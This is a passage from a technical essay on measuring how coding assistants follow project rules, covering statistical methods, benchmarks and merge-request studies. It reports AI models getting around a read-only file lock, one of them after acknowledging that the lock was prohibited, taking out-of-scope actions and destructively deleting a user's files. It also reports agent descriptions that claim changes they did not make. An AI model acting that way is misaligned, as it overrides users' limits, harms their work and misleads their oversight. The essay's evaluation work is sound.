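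A perfect record has a similar problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the estimated standard error is zero when every run succeeds, even though the true success rate may be below 100%. After ten clean runs out of ten, a 95% confidence bound still allows a true rate as low as 74%.

Raising an average success rate to the power k also gives the wrong result when tasks differ in difficulty. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis rather than coding, ran GLM-5.3-Flash three times on each of 48 tasks. The model succeeded at least once on 54.2% of the tasks, including 31.2% on which it succeeded all three times, and never succeeded on the other 45.8%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, the 54.2% figure would imply a success rate of about 23% per run, and the model would have succeeded all three times on only about 1%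 of the tasks.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and an evaluator can sort constraints the same way. A rule that the assistant breaks in every run may be unclear, impossible or missing from the text the model received. If the assistant breaks a rule in three runs out of ten, it can evidently follow the rule, so rewriting the checklist is less likely to help.

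### Treating the session as the unit

The 9,133 constraint items in MTAC-IFBench come from only 100 sessions. Items within a session share a project, a conversation and often the same rule, repeated from turn to turn, so each additional verdict from a session adds less information than a verdict from a new session would. If the items were independent, a constraint rate of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 points. Because they are not, that interval is too narrow.

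A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent verdicts is

effective number = total verdicts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of verdicts per session and r is the correlation between verdicts from the same session. With 91 verdicts per session and a correlation of only 0.1, the 9,133 verdicts are worth about 910 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±2.6 points. Wen and colleagues don't report this correlation, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

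An evaluator can avoid estimating the correlation by using a *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 100 sessions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the verdicts from each session drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If each session was run several times, its runs should stay together in the first step, because ten runs of one task are no substitute for ten different tasks. To compare two assistants that did the same sessions, the evaluator calculates the difference between their scores in each draw, so that neither gains an advantage by happening to get easier sessions.

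Huang and colleagues used this method with 2,000 draws of whole items. They included only cases in which all twelve models received a clear verdict. For every pair of models next to each other in the ranking, the interval for the difference included zero, so the data couldn't establish which was better.

### Whether the assistant would have kept the rule anyway

Suppose an assistant runs the tests before committing in 90% of refund sessions when nobody asks it to, and in 95% when the context file contains the test rule. It also reproduces bugs before fixing them in 20% of sessions without a rule to do so, and in 70% with one. The test rule has the higher constraint rate, but the reproduction rule changes the assistant's behavior much more.

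A developer who only wants the tests run may not care why the assistant runs them, but the reason matters to an evaluator who wants to predict whether the assistant will follow a different rule. Developers often write down a rule because the assistant did something else without it, and a high score on rules the assistant would have kept anyway is weak evidence that it will follow rules like these.

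The most direct measure is the difference between the two conditions:

effect of a rule = constraint rate with the rule − constraint rate without it

The evaluator uses the same check in both conditions and removes only the instruction. For McMillan's "// @tracked" comment, the second term was zero. Unusual rules like that one are easy to measure, but ordinary project rules need the comparison.

### How Harness-IF measures rules that oppose defaults

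Huang and colleagues apply this idea to a large set of rules. They first built a library of 642 rules from a survey of public instruction files and from language models' proposals, which people then reviewed. Their benchmark has 60 multi-turn programming tasks, such as fixing a server bug or updating part of a web page. Each task gives the assistant 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 can be scored. Across all the tasks, 256 different rules received verdicts.

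To find out what models do by default, the researchers ran tasks with the target rule withheld on nine models. If at least five of the nine behaved the same way, that behavior determined the rule's label. A rule could match the default, oppose it or be neutral. They then defined *against-prior accuracy*, where "prior" means the default behavior:

against-prior accuracy = kept verdicts on rules that oppose the default / (kept + broken verdicts on those rules)

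Twelve models each attempted the 60 items three times, for 2,160 runs. The runs produced 37,616 verdicts of kept or broken, including 19,449 on rules that oppose the default. The table shows six of the models, with differences calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Constraint rate | Against-prior accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 points |
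| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 points |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 points |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 points |

Every model's score on the rules that oppose defaults (the against-prior rules) was below its constraint rate in the table, by 3.6 to 7.4 points and by 5.8 on average. That rate already includes the against-prior rules, which supply 52% of the verdicts, so the average gap between them and all the other rules is larger, at about 12 points. The ranking hardly changed. Opus 4.7 stayed first, while Sonnet 4.6 overtook GPT-5.5 and two other neighboring pairs swapped places.

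The formula makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Only 44.1% of the against-prior verdicts use a label from the runs with the rule withheld. Another 46.5% use a label that somebody assigned by judgment, and the origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. The labels also describe what most of the nine models did, so a rule may go against the usual default but match the default of the model being tested. Five of the nine are also among the twelve models in the main test. This overlap probably isn't the main cause of the gap, which was similar for the seven models outside the nine, at 5.6 points compared with 6.1.

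The judge is another source of uncertainty. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, either alone or after a script had narrowed the question. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases in which both gave a clear verdict. The kappa was 0.16, little better than chance, which makes the absolute scores hard to trust. The direction of the gap is better supported. Among the 5,013 verdicts that came only from scripts, all twelve models again did worse on rules that oppose defaults, by 13.1 points on average, though the scripts covered a different mix of rules.

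The benchmark also shows why an evaluator should divide failures by opportunities to fail. Assistants failed at similar rates on rules that require an action or a minimum amount (23.8%) and on prohibitions and upper limits (20.8%). The first group still accounted for 77.1% of all failures, largely because it received over three times as many verdicts. Without the rates, that share might suggest that assistants mainly forget to do things.

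### When two instructions conflict

An assistant can also break a rule because it followed another that contradicts it. Huang and colleagues studied this in a separate pilot with nine older models and four pairs of incompatible style rules. They placed the two rules of each pair in different sources, then swapped them in other runs so that a more appealing rule wouldn't make its source look stronger. Scripts checked which rule the assistant had followed, and the result was clear in 889 of 916 runs.

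System prompts, context files and user messages tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions were last at 4.56. If models always followed the latest instruction, user messages would have ranked first alone, because they come last in the text the model receives. Only six of the nine models showed this order individually, so it is only a tendency. It also differs somewhat from OctoBench, where models usually followed the user or the system prompt over the context file.

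An assistant may follow rules from one source more often overall, yet favor another source when the two conflict. In the main test, assistants kept 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts, the reverse of their order in the pilot. The rules in the main test weren't in direct conflict, and the two sources contained different rules. An evaluator should report conflicts separately and score them against the priority recorded in advance.

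### Two experiments with and without the rule

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested one prohibition on three models. They cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway through. A language model then continued each session, playing the user and inventing the results of the assistant's commands. In the continuation, the assistant had to change a file, but the system blocked the edit because the file was read-only.

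With no rule about read-only files, each of the three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. This wasn't necessarily disobedience, since a read-only file may have the wrong permissions. Lim and Neo repeated the test from the same 100 points with a rule in CLAUDE.md that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions.

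The comparison shows that the rule had a very large effect on all three models. The scores with the rule (100%, 100% and 87%) could not establish this on their own. Kimi K3's remaining breaches weren't all due to mistaking the lock for an accident, because in one session the model acknowledged the prohibition in its reasoning and then looked for a way around it. The two perfect scores are estimates from 100 sessions each, so a true breach rate of 3% would be compatible with them.

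The experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is better known for a result that sounds larger but needs more careful interpretation. The researchers gave assistants harmless requests in which it was easy to do too much. For example, a user asks the assistant to tidy a messy folder that contains some obvious trash and the only backup of the project's passwords. An action counts as out of scope if the user didn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive.

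Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a block of text called "Scope of consent", which set out what the user had authorized. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Out-of-scope runs with the consent text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

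The rise from 0% to 17.1% therefore comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rise was 11.9 points.

The effect was much smaller in the researchers' main set of 500 scenarios, where they also varied the style of the request, the files and the temptations. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement about limits and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference of 2.6 points. With about 170 scenarios in each group, a 95% interval for that difference would run from roughly −5 to +10 points, which includes zero but excludes a 17-point effect. Qu and colleagues describe the 76 scenarios as a hand-picked set that is sensitive to the consent text, so the larger figure is best read as an upper bound.

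Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the analysis treats every run as independent although the 500 scenarios are variations on 101 originals, about five of each. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. In a repeat with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 without the consent text went out of scope in 6.6% of runs instead of 21.1%.

For anyone measuring constraints, the experiment mainly shows the need to choose the baseline carefully. A test that spells out every limit measures whether the assistant follows them, while one that omits them measures whether it can infer what the user would allow. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), uses three versions, in which the user says nothing about an action, allows it or forbids it. The version that allows the action can reveal a check that reports a breach even when the assistant has permission.

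### Weighting breaches by severity

The formulas so far treat a misplaced comment and a deleted database as one breach each. The obvious remedy is to give serious constraints more weight:

weighted constraint rate = total weight of kept constraints / total weight of kept and broken constraints

Huang and colleagues label rules as MUST, SHOULD or MAY, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, but don't use the weights in their published scores. Qu and colleagues assign weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 to out-of-scope actions, from low to critical severity. They add up the weights and report the number of critical actions separately.

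Models with similar rates can differ widely on that separate count. In the Codex CLI harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 5.4% of the 500 scenarios and MiniMax-M2.7 in 6.6%, too close to distinguish statistically. But Sonnet 4.6 took three critical actions and MiniMax-M2.7 took twelve.

A weighted average can still hide a disaster. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case based on one user's since-deleted Reddit post. The user had asked Claude Code to make a series of repairs to software for analyzing stock-options data, working on copies of the files and leaving the originals alone. By this account, ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly.

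The eleventh job involved replacing an old test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. These pointed to the user's working files. When the assistant cleared out the environment, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored file contents and history in the local Git repository. Commenters on Reddit criticized the user for having no remote backup.

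Suppose an evaluator had scored these eleven jobs on five constraints each, and the assistant had broken only the rule about the originals, once. The constraint rate would be 54 out of 55, or 98%. If that rule had a weight of 8 and the other four each had a weight of 1, the weighted rate would still be 94%. Adding more routine jobs would raise the rate further, even though the files had been lost.

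*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and setting minimum acceptable results before the runs. It also recommends reporting the frequency and severity of errors. For coding assistants, an evaluator could require a constraint rate of at least 90% on ordinary rules and, separately, no deletions outside the permitted folder in any run, so that a high score on formatting can't compensate for lost files.

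Severity has more than one dimension, and Lim and Neo have their judge assess separately how flagrant a breach was and how much harm it could do. The deletion did enormous harm, but by the user's account the assistant seems not to have realized where the junctions led. Kimi K3's attempts to get around a rule it had just acknowledged were more flagrant, but they could damage nothing because the session was simulated. Blocking writes to the original files would have prevented the deletion, while a clearer instruction might not have. Kimi K3 made its attempts despite already having both a clear instruction and a lock.

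To learn about rare, serious breaches, an evaluator also has to create opportunities for them. In ordinary refund sessions, an assistant may never encounter a link from the refunds folder to the rest of the service, and if it doesn't, even a thousand clean sessions won't show how it handles one. The evaluator can put such a link in a test fixture, with disposable files at the other end, and ask the assistant to clear out the folder.

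## Checking rules against real merge requests

An evaluator who builds a test session can record everything the assistant does in it. Real work with coding assistants usually leaves a much thinner public record, which consists of merge requests. The dataset paper *AIDev* (2026) counts 932,791 merge requests by coding agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories. Some of these repositories have context files, so an evaluator could in principle check whether work that developers wanted done follows the rules they wrote for their own projects, but in practice much of the evidence is missing.

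### What a merge request leaves out

A merge request contains a title and description, the changed files, the commits with their messages, and any review comments. It doesn't contain the developer's messages to the assistant, the commands the assistant ran, or the edits it discarded. It shows the order of the commits but not the order of the work between them, and it doesn't show whether the developer or the assistant wrote each line.

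*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much of a session is missing from a merge request. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the assistants' tool calls. Only 59.4% of the code that assistants wrote survived into a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. Assistants wrote over 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions and none of it in 25.0%. In the other 33.9%, both the developer and the assistant contributed.

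Review comments could fill some of the gaps, since reviewers know a project's conventions. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most interventions on agents' merge requests gave guidance, for example by enforcing a convention. But the median merge request in that study had no comments on individual lines. A comment about a broken rule is good evidence of a breach, but a merge request may have no such comments only because nobody checked it.

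A merge request description may also mention tests. In Zarzycki's census, 27.2% of the repositories with rules on these descriptions require a test plan or evidence of verification. But if the assistant wrote the description, the evaluator has only the assistant's own account of its work, with no log to check it against.

### The refund rules without a trajectory

Suppose an evaluator receives the merge request from the refund session, together with the context file, but no trajectory.

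| Rule | What the merge request shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Every file that differs at the end | Kept, leaving aside edits that the assistant undid |
| Dependency | A new decimal package in the package list | Apparently broken |
| Reproduction | The fix and a new test | Undecided |
| Test | The commits, and perhaps the results of later automated tests | Undecided |
| Reporting | A description that may list some commands | Undecided |

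The dependency verdict is wrong because the evaluator applies the old rule from the context file. The developer allowed the package in turn four, but only in a message to the assistant. Trajectories A and B have identical patches, so they get the same five verdicts. The evaluator would miss both of B's breaches and report a dependency breach that neither assistant committed.

Rerunning the code helps a little. The evaluator can run the new test on the old code and see it fail, which shows that the test catches the missing cent. The reproduction rule was meant to ensure this, but the result doesn't show whether the assistant saw the failure before it wrote the fix. Similarly, running the whole suite on each commit shows whether the code worked at that point, but not what the assistant ran, which is what the test rule covers.

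### How Voria and colleagues matched rules to commits

Voria and colleagues measured AI coding assistants' compliance with rules across hundreds of public repositories. They judged individual commits instead of whole merge requests, so a commit that broke a rule counts as a breach even if the assistant fixed the problem in the next one.

The researchers combined a collection of context files with AIDev's record of agents' commits. Of 21,513 commits, 8,600 had a matching context file, and 6,580 of those also had data on the changed files. Removing 39 planning and merge commits left 6,541, made by Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories. The researchers also removed empty and malformed context files, which left 621 context file versions to analyze, each linked to the commits made while it was in force.

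A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from these versions, about 24 per version. It marked 6,552 of them (44.0%) as explicit, actionable and observable. That is probably too many, because only 27.7% of the sample that one of the researchers reviewed met all three criteria.

Next, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts for each of the 6,552 instructions, along with ten pairs of fixtures. Each pair consisted of one invented commit that kept the rule and one that broke it. A script received the full text of the changed files before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name. The researchers ran every script on every pair and accepted one if it met two conditions:

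1. It passed at least two of the ten pairs.
2. At least one other script agreed with it on 60% or more of the pairs it passed.

This standard is lenient, since a script could fail eight of its ten pairs and still qualify. Voria and colleagues had first tried to require exact agreement between scripts, but almost no instruction met that requirement in a pilot. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model wrote all the scripts and fixtures from the same description of compliant behavior, so one misinterpretation of that description could appear in all of them. Of the 4,123 instructions that received an accepted script, all ten scripts agreed for 825 and only two agreed for 589.

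Finally, the researchers looked for commits to which each rule might apply. They counted a commit as applicable if it changed at least one file of a type that appeared in the rule's fixtures, such as a Python file. Rules that concerned only the commit message or branch name applied to every commit. About half the rules with a script had no applicable commits. The remaining 2,053 produced 18,594 verdicts, one for each pair of a rule and an applicable commit.

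| Stage | All instructions | Implementation details | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit and actionable | 8,726 | 3,738 | 118 |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 3,279 | 99 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 2,008 | 48 |
| With an applicable commit | 2,053 | 1,022 | 18 |

The results therefore cover 13.8% of the candidate instructions. Half of these concern implementation details, and only 18 concern security. A high proportion of security rules dropped out at each of the last two steps, first because the model often failed to produce an acceptable script, and then because few commits changed the relevant file types.

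### Rules that assistants always or never kept

On average, assistants kept a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. This average weights each rule equally, regardless of its number of commits, so it isn't directly comparable with the constraint rates from test sessions, which weight each verdict or turn equally.

Assistants kept 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every applicable commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and only 171 in some but not all, so few rules had rates near the average. This is partly because many rules applied to very few commits. The median rule had three applicable commits, and the 540 rules with just one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%.

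The small number of commits per rule can't fully explain this pattern, however. Among the 819 rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were still either kept in every applicable commit or broken in every one. If assistants had a 60% chance of keeping each of these rules in each commit, independently of the other commits, that figure would be under 9%.

Voria and colleagues conclude that assistants tend to either follow an instruction in a context file or ignore it, with little in between. The measurement could also produce this pattern. A script that checks for the wrong thing will report a breach every time, and one that can't detect breaches will report compliance every time. If a file already breaks a rule and several commits change that file, the script may count a breach for each commit. The split does appear in the data, but the results depend on the scripts and repositories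 as well as the assistants, so it doesn't establish that assistants ignored 37.3% of the rules.

The subject of a rule mattered less than it appears from the averages. Rules about the development process, such as how to name branches, averaged 34.0%, but the gap between them and other categories was no longer statistically significant once the researchers required at least three applicable commits. Only the difference between implementation details (63.6%) and testing (49.2%) remained significant throughout.

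### Differences between agents

Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained significant when the researchers excluded rules with few commits, but its lead over Codex, which had only 117 rules, did not. Copilot's lead over Claude Code is also small. In a random pair of one Copilot rule and one Claude Code rule, the Copilot rule's chance of having the higher compliance rate is only about 15 percentage points greater than the Claude Code rule's.

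Voria and colleagues describe this as an association and caution against concluding that one agent follows rules better than another. The agents' context files contain different instructions, and the repositories and programming languages also differ. The authorship labels may also be more reliable for some agents than for others. Copilot usually commits under its own account and Claude Code under the developer's, so commits attributed to Claude Code may contain more of the developer's own edits.

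The statistical test probably also makes the difference look more certain than it is. It treats each rule as independent, although many rules come from the same file and are judged on the same commits. The researchers also extracted rules from each version of a file separately, so a rule that stayed through several versions can count several times.

Ignoring similarities within a repository can change a study's results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether developers change agents' code sooner than human code after a merge, using 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. Developers appeared to change code by the agent Devin sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for similarities within a repository. Three is no more than chance would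 produce. An evaluator comparing how well agents follow rules should therefore resample whole repositories, just as an evaluator of test sessions should resample whole sessions.

### Uncertain authorship

AIDev identifies agents' work by the traces they leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the search terms, which include bot account names, branch names that begin with "copilot/", and the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Voria and colleagues used only commits with strong signals of this kind but have no measured error rate for the labels.

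The signatures that coding agents leave on their work are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text and that Cursor lets them turn it off. They cite a finding that 5.0% of 6,618 merge requests in the AIDev dataset's human group contained explicit signs of an agent. They also describe a merge request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits carried no agent's signature, so a dataset that relies on signatures would label them as human.

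The signature is AIDev's only evidence that a merge request came from Claude Code. *AgenTag* (2026) found the "Co-Authored-By" line in all 458 Claude Code merge requests in a curated part of the dataset. Some projects in Zarzycki's census ban crediting the AI. If Claude Code obeys that ban, its work has no signature and drops out of the sample. An evaluator who checked the ban on this sample would therefore find that Claude Code broke it almost every time, even if it nearly always complied.

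Evaluators can't yet identify unsigned agent commits from the code itself. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from signed agent commits, trained programs to tell these commits from human ones, and tested the programs on repositories they hadn't seen. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits. The best program found about half of these, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were human. It relied heavily on the length of the commit message, which in a typical repository was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same repository and month, the program did only slightly better than guessing.

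A correct label on a commit doesn't show who wrote each line. Even with complete session logs, Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of sessions unambiguously to committed code, because one session can contribute to several commits and one commit can include code from several sessions. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line, but not whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

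If an evaluator examines only the final code, a developer who corrects a breach before committing makes the assistant look more compliant than it was, and one who adds a careless edit makes it look less compliant. Corrections may be common. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of Claude Code's merged merge requests underwent further changes, including adjustments to fit project conventions.

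### Whether the assistant had the rule

Matching a commit to the right version of a context file by date is complicated because each commit has two dates. The author date is when someone first made the commit, and the committer date is when someone applied it to the branch. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that AIDev stores neither, so its researchers had to retrieve both from GitHub.

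A commit's author date and committer date can differ after a *rebase*, which reapplies existing commits on top of newer code. Suppose an assistant writes a refund function on Monday, a maintainer adds a rule about function names on Tuesday, and the developer rebases on Wednesday. The committer date is now Wednesday, so a check that uses it would wrongly apply Tuesday's rule to the function. Using the context file from the preceding commit leads to the same mistake, because after the rebase that commit also contains the new rule. Using the author date, which is still Monday, avoids the mistake.

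Even if an evaluator checks a merge request against the right version of the rules, the model may never have seen them. In controlled runs, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents opened files containing a project's rules on AI contributions in only 3.5% of runs, not counting AGENTS.md, which the harness always loaded. A merge request can't show whether the model ignored a rule or never saw it. The difference may not matter to a developer, but an evaluator who wants to fix the problem needs to know it.

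The evaluator doesn't see instructions given in the chat. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the assistant or pushed back in about half of all turns, and any such message may change a rule. The evaluator therefore wrongly records a breach when a developer has permitted an exception, as in turn four of the refund session, and never checks rules that a developer adds in the chat. Outdated rules and missing permissions probably lower measured compliance more often than they raise it.

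### Old code and existing habits

The scripts in Voria and colleagues' study received the full text of each changed file but no list of changed lines. A script that checked only the new version of a file would count an existing violation against the assistant, even if the assistant had edited a different part of the file. It may also report compliance because of old code. For example, if a rule requires each file to contain an error handler and the file already has one, the file may pass even though the assistant added new code without one.

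Baumann and colleagues avoided the first problem when they looked for security flaws by running the same scanner on the code before and after each commit and counting only the new findings. An evaluator can do the same with a script that checks a rule. If the script reports a breach in both versions, the commit may not have caused it. The script should list each breach and its location, because the assistant may have added a second breach to a file that already had one, and a pass or fail result wouldn't show that.

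Comparing versions shows what changed but not whether the rule caused the change. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they had no commits made under the same conditions without the rule. They argue that their criteria favored project-specific instructions, which an assistant is less likely to follow by chance. That seems reasonable for some rules, but an explicit and actionable instruction can still be ordinary, such as adding tests for new features, which an assistant might do without being told.

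Since projects add rules over time, an evaluator could run each script on the agent's commits from before the rule existed. This comparison would be rough, because the model may have changed since then, and developers often add a rule just after something has gone wrong. Compliance might then rise even if the rule had no effect. The 59.8% may accurately measure how often code agrees with the rules, but without any comparison it probably overstates how much of that agreement the rules caused.

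### Scripts that pass by default or misread the rule

Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 2,569 (62.3%) returned "kept" for a commit that touched no relevant files. Each of these verdicts would be a vacuous pass, because the commit contained nothing relevant to check, so Voria and colleagues needed to filter the commits first.

Their filter removes the clearest cases where a rule can't apply, such as checking a rule about Python names on a commit that changes only a settings file. But it filters only by file type, so it keeps many commits that offer no opportunity to break the rule. Suppose a rule requires a test for every new function in the payments service. A commit that only corrects a spelling mistake in a Python comment passes the filter, and a permissive script reports that the assistant kept the rule.

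A controlled test can define opportunities more exactly. Tsuchida and colleagues scored a rule about Python functions and excluded the 284 of 4,128 sessions in which the assistant had not added or changed a Python function. Doing the same for mined commits would require a separate test of whether each rule applies, and that test could also be wrong.

One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts, of which only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked the intended behavior. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule, which makes a script too strict and lowers measured compliance. Less common faults included missing imports, conditions that could never be true, and a typing error that silently disabled half of a check, which would make the script too lenient.

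### Code and records that outsiders can't examine

All these studies use public repositories, and often only popular ones. AIDev provides commits and file changes only for repositories with more than 100 stars. Company code may have different rules, stricter review and less public documentation for a model to learn from, so the results may not apply to it. SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

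Failed work is also less likely to become public, because a developer who dislikes an assistant's changes can delete them without opening a merge request. Baumann and colleagues have the same problem, because their tool publishes nothing if the developer abandons all the assistant's output. They calculate that if such sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100. Nobody knows the real share. If developers tend to abandon work that breaks their rules, samples of merge requests make assistants look more compliant than they are.

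Some projects also *squash* a merge request when they accept it, which combines all its commits into one. An evaluator who reads only the main branch then can't see that the assistant broke a rule in one commit and fixed the violation in a later one, or tell the assistant's commits from the developer's. The original commits often remain on the merge request's page, so evaluators should collect them from there.

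A company that evaluates its own merge requests has fewer of these problems, but it has to protect the data. Prompts and command output can contain passwords, access keys and customers' details. Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove personal information and another to remove credentials before releasing their data. This is necessary, but an evaluator may then be unable to tell whether an assistant copied a real key into its answer. Checks for secrets should therefore run inside the company on the original record, and the company should share only the verdicts.

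### Why nobody knows the net error

The errors push in different directions:

| Source of error | Probable effect on measured compliance |
|---|---|
| The developer's edits in an agent's commit | Up or down |
| An outdated rule, or a permission given only in the chat | Mostly down |
| An old breach in a changed file | Down |
| Old code that satisfies the rule | Up |
| No comparison without the rule | None on the rate itself, but the rule's effect looks larger |
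| A script that passes when nothing applies | Up |
| A script that requires one example of many valid forms | Down |
| Abandoned work | Probably up |

Voria and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the overall direction of the measurement error. In discussing their results, they call reported non-compliance a lower bound, because a commit that wrongly passes the filter can only add to apparent compliance. That is true of this one error, but in their limitations section they say that overly strict scripts have the opposite effect and that they can't quantify the net effect. The second statement is the better guide to the 59.8%. The study's counts allow rough bounds on the true figure, but not a corrected one.

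The review of 94 scripts doesn't establish which kind of error is more common, because the sample came from all the accepted scripts, about half of which never had an applicable commit to check. The published results also don't show whether the faulty scripts tended to produce high or low scores. Separate samples from the 1,116 rules that assistants apparently always kept and the 766 they apparently never did would be more useful. For each rule, a reviewer would read the original instruction, the script and one of the commits it judged. Vacuous passes would turn up mainly in the first group, and overly strict scripts and old breaches in the second. A few hundred cases would be enough to compare the errors, and one person could read them in perhaps a week or two.

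## Comparing fixtures with live repositories

Over a quarter of the scripts that Voria and colleagues reviewed passed their fixtures but implemented the rule incorrectly. Fixtures are still useful, because an evaluator who has only live merge requests can't easily tell whether a check is faulty or the assistant broke the rule. The evaluator needs to know how far results on fixtures apply to live repositories.

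### What a fixture leaves out

A fixture's correct verdict is known in advance, and its code starts with no earlier violations. Its author can write as many cases that violate the constraint as cases that follow it, and anyone can rerun the same check on them later.

For the folder rule in the refund example, a pair of fixtures might be one commit that edits a file in the refunds folder and one that edits a file outside it. A check that compares paths classifies both correctly. In a live repository, the same check will run on cases that nobody designed. The package manager may rewrite a *lock file* (a generated list of exact package versions) at the top level when the assistant adds the decimal package. The developer may have edited another folder in the same commit. Somebody may have renamed the refunds folder without updating the context file, or a second context file may allow edits to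 shared code. In some of these cases, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the assistant broke the rule.

Merge requests in live repositories rarely come with a reference answer to grade against. Maintainers reject many of them, but a rejection alone doesn't show which rule was broken. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output and found that maintainers had closed most of them without comment or review.

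### When breaches are rare

A check that is equally accurate on fixtures and live cases can still look much worse on the live ones. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of kept constraints and 95% of broken ones. An evaluator runs it on 1,000 fixtures, half of which contain a broken constraint, and on 1,000 live cases, 2% of which do.

| | Fixtures | Live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraints | 500 | 20 |
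| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 28% |
| Share of "kept" verdicts that are correct | 95% | 99.9% |

The check makes mistakes at the same rate in both columns. But the live cases include 980 kept constraints, and 5% of those come to 49 false alarms, more than twice the number of real breaches. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = b × specificity / (b × specificity + (1 − b) × (1 − sensitivity))

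where b is the share of constraints that are broken. As before, sensitivity concerns kept constraints and specificity broken ones. For 95% of live alarms to be correct in this example, the check could raise a false alarm on only about one kept constraint in a thousand.

The measured constraint rate is also less accurate on the live cases, at 93.2% when the true rate is 98%. On the balanced fixtures, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the measured rate matches the true rate of 50%. Correcting for judge error can fix the overall rate for the live cases, but it doesn't identify which of the 68 alarms are false.

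Some real breaches are about as rare as in this example. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' merge requests had descriptions seriously inconsistent with the code, for example by claiming changes that weren't there. Other breaches are common. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), coding agents violated 43.1% of the project policies that applied to their work. At that rate, about 94% of the same check's alarms would be correct. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the fixtures alone how reliable an alarm is, and also needs an estimate of how often assistants break the particular rule in live work.

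### Methods between a fixture and live work

Several methods combine a known or controlled element with real material. The table lists them roughly in order of realism.

| Method | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planted violations | The repository and its conventions | An assistant that chose to break the rule |
| Replayed issues | The repository, its rules and the issue | A user who replies |
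| Replayed sessions | The repository and a developer's recorded goals | The developer's actual replies to the new assistant |
| Recorded sessions | The whole session | The same work by another assistant |
| Running alongside live work | Today's repository, rules and tasks | Review, merging and their consequences |

### Planting violations in a real repository

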